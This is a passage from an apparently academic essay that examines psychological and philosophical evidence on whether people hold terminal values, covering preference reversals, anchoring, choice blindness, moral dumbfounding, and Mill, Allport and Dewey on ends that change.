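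A goal's height on the interview chart had almost no correlation with how important students rated it (−0.09), while its total number of links to other goals had a strong one (0.74). These figures are imprecise because they are based on only eleven goals. Still, "get far in your career" came out near the top of the chart, although students rated it as less important than many of the others.

None of this rules out terminal values, since two things that a person values for their own sake can also support each other. But it makes it risky to treat the top rung of a ladder as someone's terminal value. Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, defend the method by arguing that its results are less ambiguous when researchers meet its assumptions. Their argument supports running the interviews carefully, but even a careful interview would not show that the hierarchy existed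 beforehand.

### How long the answers last

If people made up their values each time they were asked, their answers should vary a lot from one year to the next. Researchers usually check this with rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is high if the people who cared more about power than others did the first time still do the second time.

People's values are moderately stable over short periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reviews an Australian study in which scores two years apart correlated at 0.58 for self-direction, the most stable value, and 0.26 for power, the least stable. Other studies found more stability over three years. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that values were nearly as stable as personality traits, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in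 mid-to-late adolescence* reports medium to high stability among 465 high-school students.

These correlations understate how stable the values themselves are, because questionnaires are noisy. If a questionnaire is equally reliable on both occasions and its errors are independent,

$$r_{observed} = r_{true} \times \text{reliability}$$

If reliability were 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, the observed correlation of 0.58 for self-direction would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.83, and the 0.26 for power to about 0.37. Noise could therefore explain much of the change in self-direction but not most of the change in power.

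People's values shift over decades. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels that followed people for 18 and 26 years, and found that all four groups of values changed up to the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important. A terminal-value view can easily accommodate this if it allows ends to change. The changes are also orderly. Among the high-school students, they followed a pattern that matched Schwartz's circle.

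*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's reports of someone's values were no less stable over three years than that person's own reports. This is some evidence that the stability doesn't come only from people repeating a familiar description of themselves, although an acquaintance can hold on to a fixed impression too.

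Some of the similarity between a person's answers on two occasions isn't personal at all. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found considerable agreement across societies about which values matter more and which matter less. If nearly everybody rates benevolence above power, one stranger's profile will resemble another's, and a person's profile will resemble their own from three years ago for the same reason. (Rank-order correlations avoid this problem, since they compare each person with the others.)

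Stability also doesn't show whether people value something as an end or as a means. Someone who wants money only as a means has reason to rate wealth highly every year, because money is useful for almost anything. And someone who works out an answer only when asked could reach the same answer each time if the question and their circumstances stay the same. When researchers change the question, as in the experiments in the next section, people often change their answers.

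### How well the answers predict behaviour

People's stated values are somewhat related to their behaviour. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, studies have linked values to many specific behaviours and found that the behaviours form the same circular pattern as the values. The strength of the link depends on the value. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes an earlier study by Bardi and Schwartz in which tradition was strongly related to matching behaviour and security only marginally. This may be because most people take precautions such as locking their doors, however much they care about security.

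*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* describes the usual effects as weak to moderate. By convention in psychology, a weak correlation is about 0.1 and a moderate one about 0.3, which account for 1% and 9% of the differences between people. Even these effects may be overestimates, because many of the studies measured behaviour by asking people about it in general terms. Someone who thinks of themselves as kind will say that they value helpfulness and that they often help, so the two answers will agree whether or not they help anybody.

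Weak prediction doesn't show that people lack ends, since one end can outweigh another. People can also apply the same value differently. The Southwest China paper gives the example of Turkish respondents who value equality as much as people elsewhere do, but value equality between men and women less.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to study behaviour closer to what people choose for themselves. They had 176 people complete a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then imagine being in a room with a list of ordinary objects. Each person had to invent at least three tasks to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. Independent raters judged how novel and fun the tasks were, without knowing who or what had produced them.

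People who valued openness to change more invented tasks that the raters found more novel ($b = 0.152$, $p = 0.017$) and more fun ($b = 0.146$, $p = 0.022$). Both effects are small. Leaning towards self-enhancement rather than self-transcendence made no detectable difference to either rating. Lu and colleagues also gave each participant's scores to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and had it invent tasks. Its tasks did not follow the human pattern. About three-quarters were mental or artistic, and only 5% were relaxation or household activities, compared with 32% of the tasks that people invented.

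This is better evidence than a second questionnaire would be, because raters judged the participants' originality instead of the participants judging it themselves. However, the participants had just answered questions about their values, which may have prompted some of them to think about novelty. Even a much larger effect would not show that anyone valued novelty as an end. A person might invent a strange game because they love new things, or because the instructions told them to make the time go faster and a strange game does that.

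## The argument that asking creates the answer

A single survey or interview can't show whether people already held the ends they name. Psychologists who study decisions have therefore asked for the same thing in two different ways, or secretly changed a person's answer and handed it back. Many of them have concluded from the results that people build their answers while responding, a position called the construction view.

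Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, explains the view that asking creates the answer with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like someone whose values exist as body temperature does and who reports them with some error. Another calls pitches as they are, like someone who knows their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them", like someone whose values form only when they are asked about them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences fits the third umpire best.

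Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) is more cautious than its title suggests. Fischhoff contrasts the view that people have a ready answer to any question about their values with the view that they hold only a few basic values and must work out the rest. Someone may be certain that they care about their children's health, yet have to invent a figure when asked in a survey what they would pay for cleaner air. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further, arguing that no store of hidden beliefs and motives lies beneath conscious thought. In his view, people improvise, and they stay roughly consistent because they draw on memories of earlier improvisations.

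The AI safety researcher Alexey Turchin makes this claim about terminal values in particular. He says that people who are asked for their ultimate goals don't know them and put together a socially acceptable list, with items such as family and friendship. Most people live successfully without such a list, although they can tell when they want a glass of water.

As an argument, the construction view runs like this:

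1. If a person held a value before anyone asked about it, equivalent questions about it would get matching answers.
2. If a person held a value before anyone asked about it, they would notice when somebody replaced their answer with the opposite one.
3. In many experiments the answers don't match, or people don't notice the replacement.
4. So in those cases the person did not hold the value beforehand, and made up the answer while giving it.

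The conclusion doesn't imply that people lie or answer at random. But premises 1 and 2 set a strict standard for a real value. It must be definite enough to decide the exact question the researcher asks, and the person must remember how they decided it. Most of the disagreement about the experiments is about whether a real value must meet that standard.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

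Some of the best-known evidence comes from the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | +9 chips |

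Each person first chose between the safe bet and the long shot, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. It violates *procedure invariance*, the principle that a person's ordering of two options should not depend on how a researcher measures it.

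The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work to discredit it. They raised the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and checked whether people behaved oddly because psychologists were running the experiment, but the reversals remained. In a later study, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly from people overpricing the long shot.

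Slovic attributes this to how people set a price. They start from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and don't lower it enough. When the prizes were dinners and cinema passes instead of money, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The same thing happens when the stakes are moral. In one problem, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by the numbers they supplied, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

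These effects are large, and the people in the road safety problem can't all have been reporting a fixed exchange rate between lives and money. But they presumably still cared about lives. Someone who cares about both, but has never decided how much money a life is worth, would be easy to push either way. The reversals are therefore strong evidence against a complete ordering of outcomes, but much weaker evidence against the existence of ends.

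Slovic cites two teams that eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders would have behaved the same way whether they had discovered what they had wanted all along or had learned that inconsistency was expensive.

### Prices that follow a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to show that the value people place on even a box of chocolates is largely arbitrary. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of the purchases were real.

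Students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Psychologists call a number that influences later answers in this way an *anchor*. Yet about 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The paper's title refers to this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings.

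Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. Their digits are 25, and they say yes to the ordinary wine at $25. From then on they have to price both bottles above $25, with the better one higher. An economist who saw only the later answers would find orderly preferences and might never suspect that they depended on a social security number.

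Wine has a market price that students could try to guess, so another experiment used an unpleasant noise. After hearing a 30-second sample, 132 people at MIT named the smallest payment they would accept to hear more. Those who had first considered hearing it again for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The high anchor raised the average price from 19.6 to 25.2 cents, a 29% difference that was about half the original one and not statistically significant ($p = 0.253$). Maniadis and colleagues capped extreme answers, as the original study had, and without the cap the difference vanished. They say their evidence alone isn't conclusive.

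Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argued in a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that this was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left the low anchor little room to pull them down. Measured against the spread of people's answers, the effect in Bologna was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71. Maniadis and colleagues put the original effect at about 0.94, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.38. An effect of 0.6 would fit both experiments. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment in class every year. The version he ran for the post used a ticket to see Jerry Seinfeld, and he counts it as a successful replication.

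Other results give the original less support. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found only very weak anchoring for common goods. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis combined 53 studies of anchored prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of anchoring in general, found a large effect even after correcting for publication bias, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number. Maniadis also found larger effects when the anchors were not random.

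That detail matters because someone who offers more for a wine after hearing a high price may reasonably think that the price reflects the wine's quality. The resulting value looks arbitrary only when the number is obviously meaningless, and the effect seems to be weakest in that case. Anchoring probably does change what people will pay, but by less than the difference between $16 and $56 suggests.

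The price a person would pay for a keyboard is also only indirectly related to their terminal values. People want keyboards for what they can do with them, and to price one they have to consider their budget, what shops charge and what else they could buy. The students could have been unsure about all of that and still quite clear about what they wanted from life.

### Defending the opposite opinion

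Moral opinions should be closer to people's terminal values than keyboards are. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. About half rated 12 general moral principles, and the others rated 12 issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Both groups used a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement).

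A trick clipboard reversed some of the answers. A slip of paper with some of the statements on it was lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should. The experimenter then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

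People corrected only 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who claimed afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. This failure to notice a switch is called *choice blindness*. Three raters who read transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. The average undetected switch moved an answer 4.4 points along the scale, so not all of the original opinions were weak.

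*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the simpler experiment in which choice blindness first appeared. People picked the more attractive of two faces and explained their choice, but on three of 15 trials the experimenter had handed them the other face. They missed 87% of the switches at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists later demonstrations with consumer goods, political preferences and psychiatric symptoms. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), people may even come to like the swapped option more.

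Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that people who accept a reversal never had a real opinion, because this would imply that about half of Swedes have no views on the most prominent moral issues in the news. They are just as reluctant to blame the survey, which was ordinary.

A third possibility is that people care about both values in a statement but have no settled view on which matters more. This fits the content of the statements, nearly all of which set one value against another. One principle concerns whether protecting people's personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, and the e-mail question sets privacy against safety. Somebody who cares about both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for either side. When the clipboard shows that they chose safety, they have real reasons to offer, and they may well trust the paper over their memory of one tick among 12.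 The experiment would count more directly against the terminal-value view if people defended, say, the claim that their own children's suffering doesn't matter.

### Condemning without a reason

In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, found something close to the reverse of choice blindness. They told 30 students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. The pair use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many students then ran out of reasons but wouldn't change their minds. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*, and takes it to show that people usually judge by intuition and find reasons afterwards.

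Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the students may have had good reasons. In the story, nobody comes to harm, but when Royzman and colleagues asked people what they believed, many still expected harm. Others thought incest wrong in itself, which is also a reason, though an interviewer who accepts only harm as a reason will not count it. After the researchers set both groups aside, hardly anyone was dumbfounded.

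Cillian McHugh and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), thought this set aside too many people, because agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that it produced the judgement. When they excluded only people who had also given the reason in their own words, they again found some dumbfounding. They also found that few people applied the harm reason consistently to other cases.

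However that dispute ends, dumbfounding only partly supports the construction view. It suggests that people make up some of their reasons when an interviewer presses them. But their condemnation survives after the interviewer has refuted those reasons, as one would expect if they had held it before the interview. Hume's man who exercises also runs out of answers, and Hume took that as a sign that he had reached an ultimate end. Hall and colleagues note that if people had strong moral gut feelings about e-mail surveillance, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them, and for many it didn't. People probably have firm reactions to some things, such as incest, but not to many questions of policy.

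### Values as a description

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, sort theories of value into internalist and behaviourist camps, which correspond roughly to Dietrich and List's mentalism and behaviourism about preferences. Turchin, whose own critique is closer to the behaviourist camp, argues that "human values" is a useful description of behaviour, not an object that somebody could locate. Turchin compares it to a mountain with several summits, which a mapmaker could call one mountain, two or three, depending on how fine the map is. A utility function that an engineer programs into a machine has one correct description, but if a person merely behaves as though they had goals, several descriptions may fit their behaviour equally well and may predict different actions in new situations.

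Much of Turchin's evidence concerns how strongly situations affect behaviour. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, trainee priests on their way to give a talk passed a man who needed help. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% helped him, compared with about 10% of those in a hurry. Turchin also cites Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's estimate that someone's personality or past behaviour has a correlation of at most 0.3 with what they do in a new situation. A stable habit can also result from opposed motives cancelling out. Someone who wants a dress but dreads the expense may do nothing, and an observer would see no sign of either motive.

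The hurried trainees are weaker evidence than they look. They had promised to be somewhere, and a person who values both keeping promises and helping strangers will help less often when the two conflict. Some of them may also have been too preoccupied to take in what they saw. The example of the dress even assumes that the two motives are real, because it describes a truce between them.

The height of the ground at each point on the mountain doesn't depend on the map, even if the number of summits does. Turchin accepts that descriptions of values aren't arbitrary either. This leaves room for a modest terminal-value view. On this view, there is no uniquely correct *list* of a person's ends, because "family" could be one end or six, but the person's concern for their sister is a fact about them under any sensible list.

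Sceptics about values also easily confuse the claim that people misjudge their underlying values with the claim that they have none. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Helm used the experiment with faces to argue that people don't know their own values. They wrote that people's knowledge of their own desires, like their knowledge of other people's, is "inferred and often wrong". But an inference can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about, so their claim implies that people have underlying values and see them badly. Chater denies that such values exist, and the experiment doesn't show which view is right.

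### What unstable answers leave standing

Perhaps people improvise only about things they have never had to think about. Slovic limits the construction view in roughly this way, to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Hall and colleagues' data give this idea some support. The more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement about current issues, the more often they caught the switch ($r = 0.45$), and politically active people were more likely to catch switched issues immediately than switched principles. However, people with extreme ratings also had the biggest switches, from 1 to 9 or 9 to 1, which may have been easier to spot.

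Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why people miss the switches, since wine and chocolate are familiar and the Swedish issues were in the news. People missed 31% of the switches even when they had chosen the end of the scale, and those who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than anyone else. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that whether young people noticed a switch did not depend on whether the choice concerned them personally. So the experiments do cover things that people care about, but they have hardly tested the commitments around which people organise their lives.

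Another reply is that people's values may be steady even if the methods used to measure them give varying results, just as a faulty bathroom scale can show a different weight each morning for someone whose weight hasn't changed. As it stands, this reply doesn't explain the preference reversals, because random error should produce reversals in both directions about equally often. In the casino, the method of asking pushed people in one direction. Of those who chose the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, whereas the overall figures imply that only about 11% of those who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher.

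But a consistent bias in people's answers doesn't show that they have no underlying preference either. A scale that reads heavy on carpet still measures weight, and someone who knew about the carpet could correct the reading. With preferences, though, nobody knows which method gives the undistorted answer. Slovic points out that calling the long shot "overpriced" doesn't mean that choices reveal what people truly prefer and prices distort it.

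The most basic reply is that holding a value means having a disposition, which can exist before anything triggers it. Sugar in a dry bowl is already soluble, because it already has the structure that makes it dissolve in water. In the same way, a person who has never thought about whether they would lie to protect a friend may already be disposed to say yes when asked. So the fact that a person has only just formed an answer doesn't show that they lacked the value it expresses. This reply fits well with the terminal-value view, which is about people's dispositions rather than sentences stored in their heads.

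The reply counts too many dispositions as values. The student who offered $56 for a keyboard also had a disposition beforehand, to offer about $56 if first made to think about a large number. If every disposition to answer a question counted as a value, no value could ever be constructed by asking. Sugar dissolves in tea, rain and saliva, which is why it makes sense to attribute solubility to the sugar rather than to a particular cup. A value should likewise show up in answers to many different kinds of question.

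### Asking in many independent ways

One way to test this is to ask about the same value in several independent ways. The answers should converge if the value existed before the question, and vary with the question if asking created them. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended similar reasoning for psychological tests in 1959.

A little algebra shows how the test separates construction from noise. Suppose that person $i$'s answer, when a researcher uses method $m$ on occasion $t$, has three independent parts:

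$$y_{imt} = v_i + c_{im} + e_{imt}$$

Here $v_i$ is what the person brings to every way of asking, $c_{im}$ is what this way of asking draws out of this person each time, and $e_{imt}$ is passing noise. With variances $\sigma_v^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ that are the same for every method, the correlation between two occasions is

$$r_{same} = \frac{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad r_{different} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

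for the same method used twice and for two different methods. Dividing one by the other removes the noise:

$$\frac{r_{different}}{r_{same}} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

Suppose a questionnaire correlates 0.8 with itself a month later. If it also correlates 0.6 with people's costly choices, three-quarters of the repeatable differences between people carry over from one method to the other. If it correlates only 0.2 with those choices, three-quarters of them belong to the method. A person who improvises the same answer to the same question every year would score high on $r_{same}$ and low on $r_{different}$, which is why the long-run stability of survey answers can't settle the matter. (The formula compares people with one another, so it is blind to values that everyone holds equally. For those, a researcher would have to check whether each method puts the same thing first.)

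The methods have to be independent, and coherent arbitrariness shows how easily they can fail to be. Once the student has said yes to the wine at $25, the later answers agree with one another because the student remembers the first. Answers given in a single sitting may therefore agree without reflecting any value the person held beforehand. A shared script can cause the same problem. If everybody knows they are supposed to say "family", they will say it in a survey, in an interview and at a dinner party.

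Turchin lists five sources of information about someone's values: what they say, their private thoughts, their behaviour, their emotional reactions and measurements of their brain. Turchin believes that these don't converge, and gives good reasons to distrust each. For example, people talk to look good, and emotional reactions overstate urges that a person rejects. But these errors differ from one source to the next, so agreement between sources is still evidence of what someone values. If someone's speech, panic and spending all indicate the same value, a wish to look good can't easily explain the agreement.

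Passing the test shows that a value existed before the question was asked, but neither passing nor stability over time shows that the value is terminal. To identify terminal values, at least one of the methods has to remove the consequences of the thing valued, as Aristotle's thought experiment does and as devaluation experiments do for a single link between means and end.

### Which values converge

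How much money people say a noise, a bottle of wine or a cleaner sky is worth depends on how the researcher asks, even if random anchors matter less than Ariely and colleagues first reported. Answers about close trade-offs also depend on how the question is asked, whether the choice is between a safe bet and a long shot, lives and costs, or privacy and security. For these questions, the construction view looks largely right. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design surveys on environmental values should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help people build an answer they can defend. That is the opposite of Yudkowsky's picture of digging for ends, and it seems the better advice for questions of this kind.

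Comparisons are stable when one option is plainly better. Hardly any of the students in the anchoring experiment preferred the worse wine, whatever their digits. This is an easy test, but it shows that people can have a stable preference between two goods even when the prices they put on them are unstable.

People's broad priorities partly withstand this argument. The links to behaviour described earlier give them some support, but much of that behaviour was self-reported, so it hardly counts as independent evidence. Somebody who rates benevolence far above power probably did care more about benevolence before taking the survey, though how much more is uncertain.

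Some moral prohibitions seem to withstand questioning. People condemned Julie and Mark before giving reasons and kept condemning them after an interviewer disputed those reasons. Royzman and Haidt disagree about whether the prohibition is an end in itself or a stand-in for expected harm.

The best candidates for values that exist before anyone asks about them are attachments to particular people and a few lifelong commitments. A mother says that her son matters to her, and her friends would agree that he does. She panics when he goes missing in a shop and spends twenty years' income on him. She would want him to be well even if he never spoke to her again, even though she would then lose most of what she might get in return. These signs are about as independent of one another as signs of a value can be. The example is an everyday observation, not an experiment, and it is selective because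 parents who fit are easy to think of. But the experiments on bets, anchors and switched answers give no reason to think that a questionnaire created what she feels.

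## Ends that change and means that become ends

Even an end that someone held before being asked about it may have started as a means. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gives the example of money. If coins bought nothing, nobody would want them more than a heap of shiny pebbles. Yet some people come to want money for itself. They would rather have it than spend it, and may want more even as they lose interest in what it could buy. Mill thought this happened by association, with people growing attached to money itself because it helps satisfy so many other wishes. He said much the same of power, fame and virtue.

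Mill was also a hedonist who defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. He tried to account for the miser by saying that money becomes *part* of the miser's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore replied that coins can't be part of a pleasant feeling. This is a fair objection to Mill's hedonism, but it doesn't count against the example of the miser, because Moore's complaint is that Mill can't admit that people want money for itself and still say that they want only pleasure.

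The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought most adult motives have a history like this. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a full-grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. He called this *functional autonomy*. His view contradicted Freud and William McDougall, who traced adult motives back to a few instincts that everyone shares. Allport was describing a change within one person's life, whereas evolution had turned means into ends over many generations.

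Most of his examples come from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a rich banker, he still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject for life. A mother at first resents her baby and looks after him only because she fears the neighbours or the law. She comes to love him, and she sticks by him even if he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

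Each story has other possible explanations. The sailor may have loved adventure all along and gone to sea partly for that reason, in which case he didn't acquire a new end. Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it after eating their fill. In a study by Olson, rats cleaned their ears after the experimenter put an irritant on them. A month later they were still cleaning them more than other rats, although a microscope showed no irritation.

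The rats show that behaviour can outlast its original purpose, but they hardly show that clean ears had become one of their ends. Allport also applies the term "functional autonomy" to stammers, tics, phobias and a baby repeatedly throwing its spoon on the floor. Someone with a stammer doesn't value stammering, so functional autonomy covers much more than terminal values. A motive that no longer serves its first purpose may or may not have become an end.

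### An end, a habit or a mistake

In some experiments, people pursue a means further than its results justify. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied "media", tokens such as points or money that people earn by effort and then trade for something they want. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes one experiment in which students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task.

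For a second group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one earned 100. Students could trade 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but they needed 100 for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same as before, and the points had no other use. Yet more than half of this group chose the longer task and the pistachio.

Hsee and colleagues attribute such results to illusions. A hundred points looks like much more than sixty, even if the ice cream it buys is no better. Points can also make an uncertain reward look certain. And they can rise steadily with effort while the benefit of extra effort shrinks, which makes working longer seem more worthwhile than it is.

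On this explanation, the students made a mistake about how to get what they wanted. Some may instead have taken the higher score as a hint that pistachio was the better prize. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think anyone valued points for their own sake. Mill's miser is different, because he knows he won't spend the money and wants it anyway.

Habit is another possibility, and Mill himself allowed for it. He distinguished desire from will, and wrote that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". Suppose that a retired shopkeeper still drives across town to save a few pennies on bread. He may want the money for itself, or be following an old routine, or wrongly believe that he can't afford the bread nearby. Two tests would help to tell these apart:

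| What saving money is to him | He learns that the savings will bring him nothing else | The cheap shop closes |
|---|---|---|
| An end | Still wants to save | Looks for another way to save |
| A habit | May carry on driving there | Has no particular wish to save elsewhere |
| A mistake | Stops caring about the pennies | Looks for another way, unless someone corrects him |

The first test is outcome devaluation again, and the second checks whether he wants the thing or only repeats an action. Neither is enough alone. Both an end and a habit can survive the loss of further benefits, so the first test can't distinguish them. The second can't distinguish a miser from a man with a false belief, who will search for new routes just as eagerly. The results can also be mixed, since someone may drive to the cheap shop partly from routine and partly because thrift has come to matter to him.

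The tests also suggest that forgetting the reason for wanting something doesn't turn it from a means into an end. A man might save for a house and, years after getting one, still pursue money without remembering why. If someone reminds him of the reason and he then puts less effort into making money, it was still only a means. If the reminder makes no difference and he keeps looking for ways to get richer, money has probably become one of his ends.

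Of Allport's cases, the student and the mother seem the clearest examples of people who have acquired new ends. The student would presumably find other ways to study the subject if the college closed. The mother stands by her son after every practical reason to do so has gone, and no single routine could explain her behaviour, because she does whatever his latest trouble requires. But these are judgements about imagined people, and nobody seems to have run both tests on a real miser.

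### Dewey's argument against fixed ends

The people Mill and Allport describe acquire ends without deciding to. Dewey thought that people could also revise their ends deliberately, and that they reason badly when they treat an end as fixed and think only about how to reach it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that, for Dewey, people mostly act on impulse and habit, and start thinking about what to aim at when something gets in the way. An end, or "end-in-view", is a plan for dealing with the problem. For example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch and wonders whether to jump it or bridge it. She finds one log long enough, but it is narrow at one end and she has poor balance. She could fall and hurt herself badly, so the lake now seems less attractive. She might also change her mind if she saw a hungry-looking bear on the far side,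 because reaching an end has consequences too.

Dewey concluded that nobody can judge what an end is worth before working out what achieving it requires and what follows from it. Even then the judgement is provisional, because it is a prediction that a person will value the results of acting on it. For example, a woman eats ice cream because she likes it, gets a stomach ache and discovers that she can't digest lactose. She could give up ice cream, take pills or try a lactose-free kind. If that tastes as good, she has a new aim, which she will also revise if it disappoints her.

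Her reasoning has to take something for granted, such as the wish to avoid a stomach ache. Dewey accepted this. All deliberation reaches something the person simply holds dear, but they can question it on another occasion. He can therefore accept the regress argument and add that a chain of reasons can stop at different places at different times.

The philosopher Lowell Nissen argued that Dewey had not undermined the distinction between means and ends. Dewey claimed that means and ends determine each other, but Nissen replied that the relation isn't symmetrical. If a woman uses a log to reach a lake, the log helps her get there, but the lake doesn't help her reach the log. He also argued that people don't always value the means as much as the end. A patient who wants a painless tooth need not value the drill, and the drill isn't part of the painless tooth. Nissen also accused Dewey of confusing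 a goal with the plan for achieving it.

This last objection seems right about the ditch. The woman drops her plan, but she may want to be at the lake as much as ever and just think it isn't worth a broken leg. If someone laid a bridge across the ditch, she would probably walk over it. If so, her end was outweighed, like the brother's wish to save his sister when her recovery would destroy the Earth.

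Dewey gives a better example of a man shopping for a suit. The man usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit to interview for a much better-paid job. He may give style more weight to impress employers. He may also expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and choose a suit he will still like then. Dewey argues that the man's old priorities can't settle the choice because he formed them for a different life.

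If style matters to him only because it might get him the job, his ends haven't changed. But Dewey thought deliberation also changes what people like. After comparing suits carefully, the man may come to enjoy a good cut for its own sake. His reasoning about means would then have helped to change his ends.

Nissen's objections therefore leave much of the pragmatist view intact. At any one time the man can value style for itself and a bus ticket only for getting him to the interview. Dewey adds that a person's ends can change over time, and that the person can have good reasons for the change. But he gives no reason to think that *every* end is equally open to revision. The mother, for example, would hardly love her son less because he cost more than she had expected.

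### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal people. Aurel Kolnai replied in the 1960s that people do deliberate about ends. In the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's phrase could cover more than looking for means. A person often starts with a vague idea of what they want, such as an interesting holiday, and has to work out what would count as one. Henry Richardson later developed this into a general account of how people reason about ends by *specifying* them.

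Suppose that Ana, a biology graduate, wants a good career for its own sake. She can't yet look for the means to one, because she doesn't know what a good career would be for her. She might do research or teach, and either would *be* a good career, whereas a teaching certificate would only help her to get one.

Some notation makes the difference clearer. Let $G$ be the set of working lives that Ana would accept as a good career, and let $R$ and $T$ be the lives spent in research and in teaching that she has in mind. Both are specifications of her end, because every life in them also belongs to $G$:

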